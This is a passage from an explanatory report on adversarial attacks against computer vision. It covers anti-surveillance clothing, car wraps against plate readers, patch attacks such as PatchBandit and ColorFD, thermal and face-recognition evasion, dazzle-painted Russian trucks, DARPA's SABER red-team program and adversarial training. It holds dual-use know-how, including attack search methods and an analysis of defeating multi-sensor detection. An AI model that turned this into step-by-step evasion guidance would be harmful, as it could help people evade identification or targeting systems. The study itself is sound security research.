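Covered windows also block the driver's view, and the wrap makes the car easy for people to spot. According to Carscoops, Flock says its system identifies vehicles by color, damage, decals and other visible details as well as by plate. If one camera on a route did detect the Yaris, police would have a distinctive car to search for. Neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock to the test.

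The journalist Benn Jordan has used a clear license plate sticker to attack a later step, when software reads the plate of a car the camera has already detected. People can still read the plate, but the software has trouble with the characters.

### What noRecognition's clothing has been through

Swearingen also sells patterned clothing, but in June 2026 his testing was still largely in simulation, according to *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026). His program took pictures of people in plain clothes, replaced the clothes with a pattern and checked what various models detected. Sometimes a model detected the person but not the face, and sometimes it missed the person entirely.

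By August, he had run about 31 million tests and said that, between them, his patterns beat all 11 open-source models he had tried. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he calls beating a single model "a solved problem" and says he is still looking for one pattern that works on many. Of the 11 models, five find people, four find faces and two identify them, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's account of the project.

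The same account gives the most specific figures. In digital tests, a pattern covering the whole garment hid people in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%) from a detector that the project had extracted from the software of surveillance cameras in use. The people in the tests were not in the pictures used to make the pattern. The project also compares its patterns with solid black clothing of the same shape, a kind of control that the reports on the shirt and the car lack. But the account doesn't give the result for black clothing in this test, so it is unclear how much of the 61.7% is due to the pattern and how much to covering the body.

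Outsiders will find these claims hard to check. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. He also generates a separate pattern for each garment, so a successful test of one sweatshirt wouldn't establish that the next one works. Buyers haven't been put off. His crowdfunding campaign asked for $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

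In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier worries that clothing of this kind is "mostly security theater" and says there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. Camera companies have an interest in saying the clothing doesn't work. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported that when the Italian label Cap_able made similar claims for its clothes, the face-recognition vendor NtechLab said its technology worked anyway.

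### From a picture to a printed object

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested digital and printed patches on everyday objects rather than clothing. Their attack, PatchBandit, uses only a detector's boxes, labels and scores, and a limited number of queries. It selects each patch's position, pattern and size.

To choose where to put a patch, the program estimates how much it would help at each point on a grid, using clues such as overlap with the object. It also tracks how uncertain those estimates are, so it mostly tries promising places but sometimes tries others. It then improves the colors with the random-pattern method that Ilyas and colleagues used on image classifiers in 2018, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

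An attack counted as a success if it lowered the detector's confidence in the original object by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5 and 89.7% against Faster R-CNN. It succeeded on 59.1% against YOLOS, which uses a newer type of network called a transformer. The median patch covered about 8% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and under 1% for Faster R-CNN.

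The number of queries the attack needs is less certain. The paper gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5 in one table and 49 in another, and 177 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. The larger figure is about 22 times the smaller in both cases, so the smaller figures may count rounds of the search rather than queries.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a patch they had computed for one bottle and photographed it on that bottle and two others. Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognized the bottles with confidence above 0.90.

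| Bottle | Distance | YOLOv5's top answer with the patch | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from the front | 40 cm | Chair | 0.59 |
| Original, tilted view | 50 cm | TV monitor | 0.35 |
| Second bottle | 54 cm | Bottle, in the wrong place | 0.41 |
| Third bottle | 54 cm | Bottle, in the wrong place | 0.81 |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues present this as evidence that the patch transfers to new objects, and it disturbed the detector every time. But by the standard they used for digital images, the last two attempts failed because the confidence in "bottle" stayed far above 0.10. The first two may have succeeded, but the paper gives only the top answer, so the score for "bottle" is unknown. Four photographs are too few to measure how much less effective a patch becomes when printed, though they suggest that a printed patch can confuse a detector without hiding the object from it.

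A shirt is also harder to design than these patches, because its one pattern has to work in every image, while PatchBandit computes a new patch for each image.

A pattern on clothing can become less effective when a fold distorts it or when a fold or bag hides part of it. Suppose a camera reports a person when its confidence is at least 75%, and its confidence without the pattern is 90%. A fully visible pattern that divides the odds by 9 lowers the confidence to 50%, so the camera doesn't report a person. If a bag hides half the pattern and the other half divides the odds by only 3, the confidence is 75% and the camera reports a person. Designers can prepare for folds by filming someone in a checkerboard shirt, measuring how the squares move, and distorting each trial pattern in the same way. This applies Expectation over Transformation, the averaging method used for road signs, to cloth.

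Distance removes fine detail, as it does on road signs. If a person 1.7 meters tall is 85 pixels tall in a camera's picture, each pixel covers 2 centimeters of clothing. Many of Swearingen's designs repeat a small tile so that part of the pattern faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. But smaller tiles have finer details, which the camera loses sooner as the wearer walks away.

Each extra frame gives the camera another chance at detection, as with a hidden road sign. A pattern that worked in 61.7% of views would work in all of five independent views only about 9% of the time, and one detection may be enough to trigger an alert.

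Patterned clothing may work better for some wearers than for others. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how the clothes were worn. The study it describes, *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), warns that people who rely on poorly tested attacks for protection may face serious danger. For example, a protester who trusts a shirt that doesn't work might go somewhere they would otherwise have avoided.

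The detector can also change, and the wearer would have no way of knowing. Koebler writes that many older anti-surveillance designs no longer work because the software has improved.

### Patterns made of heat

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a warm person stands out against a cooler street even at night. Printed colors barely affect the image. To mislead a detector that uses thermal images, an attacker has to change the pattern of warm and cool areas.

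Early designs for fooling thermal cameras used a board of small light bulbs, a suit with a pattern like a QR code, or infrared patches. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) calls these white-box attacks effective but impractical. It proposes attaching blocks inside clothing, where people can't see them but a thermal camera picks up their effect. The attacker adjusts the blocks' physical properties without access to the detector's parameters, and places them on the front, side and back of the body so that the attack works from several angles. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) uses a grid for the same purpose.

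Thermal patterns have fewer details to lose than printed ones, but their contrast fades as the wearer walks around, because a block that starts out colder or warmer than its surroundings gradually approaches their temperature. Someone who wants to avoid both ordinary and thermal cameras also needs two patterns that work at the same time. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras respond to a car's heat as well as its shape, which might be one reason the wrapped body wasn't enough.

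### Why hiding a body doesn't hide a face

A shirt that defeats a person detector may leave the wearer just as easy to identify by face, because a system can detect faces without first detecting bodies. In face recognition, one model usually finds the face and another turns it into a vector, which the system compares with the vectors of known people. If the similarity is high enough, the system reports a match.

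The attacker can try to prevent the first step or disrupt the second. To disrupt the second, the attacker can lower the similarity to their own stored picture (dodging) or raise the similarity to someone else's (impersonation). Dodging is enough for a person who only wants to stay anonymous at a protest.

Researchers have tried to fool face recognition with patterned eyeglass frames, hats, makeup, face masks and projected light. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) cites other attacks that use infrared light or modulated LED lighting. An outsider rarely knows what model a camera uses or which photograph of them the system has stored, so an attack usually has to work on models and photographs it wasn't designed for.

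A year later, *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presented a printed patch made without access to the surrogate model's parameters. The attack repeatedly tries small changes and keeps those that most reduce the similarity score. The researchers report that the patch was highly effective in physical tests against a leading face-recognition model. This is progress on transfer, but the target was a research model, not a commercial service with its own camera and checks. *Face De-Identification*, a July 2026 survey, still calls transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge. It also reports that flat accessories work less well on those systems and that anti-spoofing checks can detect them. Some researchers therefore design perturbations around the full three-dimensional shape of the face.

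In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested designers' disguises against live face recognition. They concluded that digital perturbations work well but don't capture the complexity of a live system. This criticism also applies to most of the clothing evidence.

### Privacy and lawful identification

The argument for these patterns is based on how cameras are used to monitor people. Swearingen started his project after wondering whether software would record who attended a protest. Weckert objects that the Berlin cameras can detect someone lying on the ground, which could lead police to homeless people. Police have also misused camera data. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that an internal investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, found that an officer had used license-plate readers more than 40 times to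 track a former partner.

The cameras can also help solve crimes. Kenneth Gray, a criminal justice lecturer at the University of New Haven, says in an ABC News story carried by the radio station KJLH that some unsolved crimes might have been solved if a Flock camera had been nearby. Flock says that its cameras don't identify the people in a car or record continuously. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, thinks people with concerns should take them to their city council, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). That sometimes works. DeFlock, a group that maps the cameras, counts at least 100 cities that have switched theirs off or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies. But going through a council takes time, and drivers can't vote in the other towns they pass through.

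Swearingen presents his clothing as a middle ground because the wearer is "still on video". Investigators who know where and when a crime happened could watch the footage, but they couldn't automatically search hundreds of cameras for the same person. This argument is reasonable for cameras that record all the time but weaker for license-plate readers. If a Flock camera saves nothing when it fails to detect a car, a successful wrap leaves no picture for anyone to check, even with a warrant.

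When people suggest that criminals will use his patterns, Swearingen replies that "they can already wear masks". They can, but a mask makes it obvious to everyone nearby that its wearer is hiding. He says his goal is a scarf so ordinary that someone sitting beside the wearer would have no idea what it was for. Today's patterns are too conspicuous and unreliable to give a criminal much that a mask doesn't, but a scarf that met his goal would be more useful than a mask to both protesters and criminals.

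## Painted trucks, tire-covered bombers and tests of military targeting systems

Armies also want to hide vehicles from cameras that feed AI. Since late May 2026, photographs from the war in Ukraine have shown Russian supply trucks painted with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. If so, people are now trying to fool machine vision in a war. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether the paint works. The US military started a program in 2025 to find out how vulnerable its own AI-guided machines are.

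### Stripes on supply trucks

*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks. One has roughly straight, zebra-like stripes, and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tires.

The idea resembles dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. A submarine crew looking through a periscope had to judge a ship's course and speed before firing, and dazzle's clashing shapes made that harder, though they didn't hide the ship.

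A drone's detector, by contrast, has to recognize a truck. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI Era Dazzle Camouflage on Kamaz Trucks* (2026) cites an objection from the publication Defense Express that AI recognition doesn't rely on the distance and movement cues that naval gunners used. Dazzle's record at sea is therefore a poor guide to its effect on drones. If the stripes work, it is probably because the software wasn't trained on trucks that look like this.

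The likely target is the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring of 2026 against Russian supplies up to 200 kilometers behind the front. It is made of polystyrene and costs $6,000, according to RFE/RL. The operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone dives at it without further steering. One person could therefore oversee several drones at once.

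A Russian military blogger said the trucks were painted because of the Hornet, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. Most evidence of the paint's purpose comes from such bloggers and outside experts.

### Tires on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed old tires laid on top of bombers at Russian air bases. Newdick's publication, TWZ, suggested the tires were meant to confuse missiles and drones that use image matching, which compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the target.

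During a September 2024 discussion of AI models and their data, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when someone puts tires on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of TWZ's theory. It is good evidence that a crude change can interfere with vision models, since she was a senior official responsible for military technology. But she gave no error rates, and the published quotation is about models in general. She didn't say that tires had ever caused a Ukrainian missile to miss a bomber.

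Russian forces have also shaded warships based in Crimea to break up their outlines. At some bases they painted the shapes of aircraft and submarines on the ground, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. These decoys are a low-tech appearing attack, and the tires and stripes are hiding attacks.

### Why unfamiliar paint might work

Developers train a military detector on many labeled pictures of its targets. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the detector learns which colors, patterns and textures go with each label. For Russian trucks, RFE/RL suggests that forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues. Stripes cover some of the green and add edges unrelated to the truck's shape.

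Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution" and may work better than many people expect.

As with patterned clothing, the paint only has to lower the software's confidence below its threshold. The software might still report a truck without identifying it as a Russian military one.

How much the detector's confidence drops depends on which features it has learned to rely on. Stripes change a truck's color and texture but leave its size, wheels and shadow mostly unchanged, so they might fool a detector that relies mostly on color but not one that relies mostly on shape. The accounts of the Hornet don't describe its software in enough detail to tell which features it uses.

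Military developers also have a reason to make their detectors strict. De Cubber points out that nobody would want a system trained on military buses to start detecting school buses. These roads carry both civilian and military traffic, so a detector loose enough to recognize a military truck in any paint would also flag more civilian trucks. A stricter detector makes fewer of these mistakes but is easier to evade by repainting a truck.

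### Human operators and thermal cameras

Stripes that confuse software can make a truck easier for a person to spot. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes drone strikes. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a July update from Humphreys's lab, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, notes that remote human operators still fly the battlefield drones. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a drone's camera.

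As an invented example, suppose the software flags 90% of plain trucks but only 45% of striped ones. An operator watching one drone's video closely might then spot 60% of the plain trucks the software missed and 90% of the striped ones it missed, because the stripes stand out. Together, the operator and the software would find 96% of plain trucks and 94.5% of striped ones, so the paint would reduce detection by only 1.5 percentage points.

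If the operator is overseeing several drones and mostly looks at what the software flags, they might spot only 10% of the plain trucks it misses and 20% of the striped ones. Together, the operator and software would then find 91% of the plain trucks and 56% of the striped ones, so the paint would protect a large share of the trucks. The paint becomes more useful as people watch less of the video themselves, which is the trend with cheap AI drones.

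The paint's effect may also depend on the stage of the attack. Newdick assumes it is meant to disrupt software that is searching for trucks. The Russian blogger says the Hornet uses AI in the last part of its flight. By then the operator has chosen the truck, and the software may only have to follow it from frame to frame, as drones that follow people do. Such a tracker can work without having learned what trucks normally look like, and bold stripes might even make the truck easier to follow. This is a guess about how the Hornet works, but it suggests that paint is a poor defense once a drone has begun its dive.

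The other main objection concerns thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly use them alongside ordinary cameras, and that stripes would offer little protection against them. Newdick adds that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths.

Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, is more cautious. He says the outcome depends partly on how a drone combines its two cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off.

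Suppose that stripes cut the ordinary camera's detection rate from 90% to 40% and leave the thermal camera's at 80%, and that the two cameras make independent mistakes. If the drone reports a truck when either camera finds one, its detection rate falls only from 98% to 88%. If both cameras have to agree, the rate falls from 72% to 32%. A thermal camera protects the drone against paint only if the drone's software can report a truck that the thermal camera alone detects. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it lets anyone who fools one camera hide from the whole system.

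### Training drones to recognize the stripes

Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University expects that Ukraine could also retrain its software once its drones have encountered enough striped trucks. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. The leaf-like design had already appeared by the beginning of June.

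Newdick notes that developers can train algorithms in a digital environment, where adding stripes to a virtual truck should be easy, so they may not have to wait for thousands of real trucks. After that training, the paint could become a liability, because a drone could search for the stripes themselves. Newdick argues that nothing else on the battlefield looks like the stripes, so a striped vehicle would be treated as hostile by default.

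But it is unclear whether training a detector on a few patterns would prepare it for all the others. Moore worried that programmers could spend a lot of time on such problems and gain little once a new pattern appeared. Repainting a truck is quicker and cheaper than collecting images, retraining a model and updating the drones. Marijan sees this as typical of a war of attrition, in which each side tries to make the other waste resources.

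She also warns that retraining could endanger civilians. A system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. This is a serious problem for Newdick's suggestion, because drones that search up to 200 kilometers behind the front will also encounter civilian vehicles and buildings.

Even a low error rate could cause many false alarms. Suppose 960 civilian vehicles and 10 striped military trucks use a road in one day. A retrained detector finds 9 of the 10 trucks and mistakenly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles, or about 10. More than half of its alerts would be wrong. The operator would have to catch each error, possibly while watching several other drones.

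Marijan describes a risk, and neither she nor the other experts cite a case where it has happened. But the risk follows from the same trade-off that makes the stripes worth trying. If a detector classifies more kinds of vehicle as targets, it is harder to hide a military truck from it, but it is also more likely to select a civilian one.

### No measured effect so far

Those who have commented on the trucks disagree about whether the paint works, and none offers measurements. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the paint on television on June 3. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026).

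Kolesnyk presumably knows how his drones perform, but he gave no figures, and a commander has good reason to tell the enemy that a countermeasure is useless. One Russian blogger's doubts are a little more credible because they go against his own side. He thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but added that only combat experience would show whether they did. De Cubber and Humphreys expect the stripes to have an effect, but they are reasoning from how detectors learn and don't report having tested one on these trucks.

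Pictures of destroyed striped trucks wouldn't settle the question, because drones destroy plain trucks too. A fair comparison would need counts of the striped and plain trucks that drones flew past without noticing, on similar roads and with the same software. Only the Ukrainian military is likely to have the records needed for this comparison, and Brave1's spokesman declined to discuss specifics.

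The stripes are an adversarial attack in the broad sense if someone painted them to make AI misjudge the trucks. Most research papers use a narrower definition, in which the attacker computes a perturbation known to lower a particular model's score. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for the trucks or the bombers, so they are better described as deliberate out-of-distribution inputs.

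Unfamiliar paint might lower a model's score a lot, barely change it, or raise it if the stripes make the truck's outline clearer. Russian crews are presumably guessing, unless they have a detector of their own to test the trucks on.

### Colored squares computed for overhead pictures

In *ColorFD* (August 2026), Guo, Qiu and colleagues tried to use a computed pattern to hide aircraft from detectors that examine overhead pictures. Their attack puts four small, solid-colored squares on each aircraft and searches for the positions and colors that hide it best. Solid squares are easier to print and attach than the finely detailed patches in many earlier attacks.

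The search uses differential evolution, which starts with a group of random arrangements. In each round, the program combines existing arrangements into new ones, queries the detector with each, and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence score for the aircraft. This is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the boxes, labels and scores that the detector returns.

A picture of an airfield usually contains several aircraft, and an arrangement of squares may hide one while exposing another. The program therefore scores each aircraft separately. If a new arrangement is worse overall but better for one aircraft, the program can copy only that aircraft's squares into the old arrangement.

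Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 407 aircraft in 100 images. They counted an attack as successful when the detector no longer reported an aircraft in the right place.

| Change to the aircraft | YOLOv3u missed | YOLOv5u missed | Faster R-CNN missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att, an earlier black-box attack | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
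| ColorFD, searching the whole aircraft | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| ColorFD, searching only sensitive regions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |
| BADEI, a white-box attack | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |

On these detectors, an attacker who saw only the outputs did about as well as one with full access. The noise results suggest that arbitrary changes achieve little by comparison. That is a weak reason to doubt that the painted trucks fool detectors, because random noise is very different from bold stripes over a whole vehicle. The paper also doesn't report how well solid squares in random colors and places would work, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the search and how much from covering parts of the plane.

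To find the sensitive regions, the program moved a solid-colored square across each aircraft and recorded where the detector's confidence changed most. Guo and colleagues then combined the results for 306 twin-engine jets into a single map. With all three detectors, the sensitive regions were mostly around the wings and the front and center of the fuselage. A satellite image from August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber with tires on some of the same parts, its wings and the top of its central fuselage. Whoever placed the tires needn't have tested a detector to choose those places, because a plane seen from above is recognizable by its wings.

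The map saves queries because the attacker doesn't have to examine each new aircraft. It also raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN on twin-engine jets to 99.4%, from 87.9% when the program examined each jet separately.

Guo and colleagues show the number of queries only in a chart, but their settings allow a rough estimate. Each of the four squares has two numbers for position and three for color, which makes 20 values in all. In common versions of differential evolution, the number of arrangements tested per round grows with the number of values. If theirs works the same way, the program tests 60 arrangements per round, or about 6,000 in 100 rounds, for a picture with one aircraft. Pictures with more aircraft would take more. An army can't send thousands of trial pictures to an enemy's targeting system, so it would have to run the search on a surrogate model or a captured drone.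 Guo and colleagues don't test whether squares designed for one detector also fool another.

In a small physical test, the researchers cut the squares from colored paper, stuck them on four metal model aircraft, and photographed the models with a fixed camera. YOLOv5u missed all four, even though the colors and positions were slightly off. That is encouraging for an attacker, but the test did not vary distance, angle or weather. Guo and colleagues warn that some aircraft took several searches and that a large shift in viewpoint or scale can weaken the attack. Viewpoint and scale would both change continuously as a drone approached a parked bomber.

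### RAND's doubts about battlefield attacks

Problems like these had already led some defense researchers to doubt that computed patterns would matter much in war. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US think tank RAND, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI posed less risk to the US Defense Department than the academic literature implied. It found many of them infeasible because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the target and a practical way to deliver the attack. It also found that ordinary deception was often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

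The Russian trucks and bombers fit that conclusion well, since paint and old tires are ordinary means of deception. But attackers now need less knowledge than many earlier studies assumed. ColorFD needs only a detector's outputs, and the FlyTrap umbrella worked on three commercial drones. Delivering an attack is still hard, particularly against a fast drone that might come from any direction.

### Why the Pentagon set up its own tests

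DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, is less certain than RAND was. According to *SABER*, the web page of its program to test military AI (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. DARPA concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

DARPA set out its reasons in its March 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Most earlier studies gave the attacker full access to the model and control over the exact picture it received. On a battlefield, the light and weather change, both sides move, and the attacker may know little about the enemy's software. DARPA therefore treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound and wants to find out how close real attacks come.

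This reading of the evidence is reasonable, although the gap has narrowed for civilian products. Researchers have fooled production cars on a test track and crashed consumer drones in flight. Those tests didn't involve military vehicles, rough terrain or an opponent trying to keep the machine working.

SABER brings together a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. Its members can use printed patterns, hacking and electronic interference, alone or together. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the program, said that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data.

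DARPA's definition of an AI attack is much wider than the one in most academic papers. It includes hacking into a vehicle to change its model's parameters, because that corrupts the AI, but not taking over the steering directly. It also includes poisoning, which can be done physically and so is relevant to the striped trucks. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the slides from the program's launch, lists manipulating the environment so that a system collects bad training data. An army that retrains its drones on footage from the front is training them on scenes that its enemy can arrange.

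### A ground vehicle and a drone

The program plans two exercises of nine months each, with four rounds of tests lasting about a week.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Self-driving off-road vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Its task | Cross rough ground to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| The red team's aim | Reduce its average speed | Reduce its success rate |
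| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras, probably with thermal imaging |
| Light | Daylight and its own lights | Ambient light only |
| Direction of approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

The red team has to fool more sensors on the ground vehicle, but it can predict the vehicle's route and prepare a pattern for the view from that route. The drone has fewer sensors but may approach from anywhere, so a pattern has to work from many angles.

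Slowing the vehicle down may be easier than making it crash. One company considering a bid assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's program for off-road driving. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, RACER software becomes more cautious when a scene looks unusual and adjusts its speed and path. If the exercise uses this software, the red team could succeed just by making the route look strange. An out-of-distribution object can help an attacker even when the AI responds sensibly to it, because a supply vehicle that keeps slowing down arrives late and is easier to hit.

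### What the attackers are told

Under the call for proposals, the red team gets no passwords, model parameters or backdoor access to the sensors in advance, and would have to obtain any of these itself. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes tests at four levels of information, which DARPA calls white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Hidden-box seems to be its name for the no-box setting.

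Running the same kind of attack at several levels would show how much an attacker loses by not seeing inside the system, a question common to most of the research on black-box attacks. It would also directly test RAND's argument about knowledge. If attacks work almost as well without inside information, keeping a drone's software secret offers little protection.

Other answers describe conditions closer to the situation in Ukraine. The red team has to consider several sensors on the same machine, and DARPA will experiment with how stealthy the attacks are. It will also judge the attacks by how they affect the decisions of the person supervising the machine. A pattern that fools the software but makes the supervisor suspicious might therefore do poorly, which is the problem with zebra stripes.

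### Scoring an attack by its cost

DARPA measures the red team with a formula that rewards speed and low cost as well as damage:

score = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower value means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in a particular exercise.

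Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers per hour. A computed pattern cuts this to 4, so P is 0.2, but the pattern takes a lot of time and money, so T and C are both 0.8. Quick paintwork along the route cuts the speed only to 10, so P is 0.5, with T and C both at 0.2. With equal weights, the computed pattern scores 1.7 and the paintwork 3.3. If damage has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the computed pattern scores higher, at 3.1 against 2.3.

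The formula reflects RAND's point about cheap deception. An army protecting thousands of trucks might care most about cost and time, while one trying to stop a single important strike might care only about damage.

DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above its starting value by the end of each exercise, which means cutting the weighted sum by about 29%. The red team could do that by working faster and more cheaply, without slowing the vehicle any further. A rising score would show that the attackers had improved, but only P would measure how badly the machine performs under attack. The weights may also differ between the two exercises, so their scores may not be comparable.

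### Contracts but no public results

DARPA told bidders to expect to start in early November 2025, but at least some contracts came later. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), an award notice, records a contract for about $3.9 million with the defense company BAE Systems on February 1, 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

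DARPA said in its answers to bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will share what it learns with the people who build the machines, but making those machines harder to fool is outside the program. Some descriptions of these contracts still make them sound defensive, such as the Military & Aerospace Electronics headline *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

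The plan allows four months of preparation before the ground exercise. If the two years began with BAE's contract in February 2026, the ground exercise would have started in June 2026 and would run until February 2027, and the drone exercise would last until November 2027. On the original schedule, the ground exercise would have ended in November 2026. On either schedule, the red team has probably run some tests on the vehicle by now and is unlikely to have finished with the drone.

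No results were public by early December 2026. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, and DARPA has to approve anything they want to publish. The success rates may stay secret even after the tests end, because an enemy could use them to learn how vulnerable these machines are.

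## Defenses and what they cost

A defender can harden the model, clean up its input, check its output or watch how people use it. Of the 47 defenses against physical attacks that Wei and colleagues count in their survey, 30 change the model or its training, 16 process the image first, and one checks the result afterward. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri add that a defense for a self-driving machine has to run in real time, adapt to new threats, use few resources and give results that people can interpret.

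### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has done their worst to each image:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the training set. The maximum is over every perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. Finding this maximum is therefore an attack, and the outer part of the formula trains the model against it.

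Nobody can find the exact worst δ for a deep network, so the program approximates it with a white-box attack that takes several small steps. With seven steps, each training update needs about eight passes through the network instead of one. The finished model runs as fast as any other model of its size.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well this works. Its standard test combines several white-box and black-box attacks, and a model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly under every attack. The best-known version uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. The table gives the CIFAR-10 figures as of April 2026, along with figures for two harder tests.

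| Test and model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, top model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), top model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, up to 4 steps), most robust model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-100 use the same 8-step limit. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The robust ImageNet figure may be slightly high, because the same method's CIFAR scores fell by two to three points when researchers designed attacks for it.

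Adversarial training protects well against attacks, including those by outsiders who cannot see inside the model. GuidedRay, the label-only attack described earlier, usually fooled an ordinary ten-class model but rarely an adversarially trained one. Still, the best defended model misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and every model in the leaderboard's top ten dates from 2024 or earlier.

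The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which models are compared. The top defended model on the leaderboard scores 93.68%, against 94.78% for the undefended one, but it is a much larger network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one, and with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. These averages include many older models, so a company that adopted the best current methods would probably lose less accuracy.

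### Defenses that only hide the gradient

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the researchers who built the leaderboard's standard test used it to retest more than 50 published defenses and found that many were more than 10 points less robust than originally reported.

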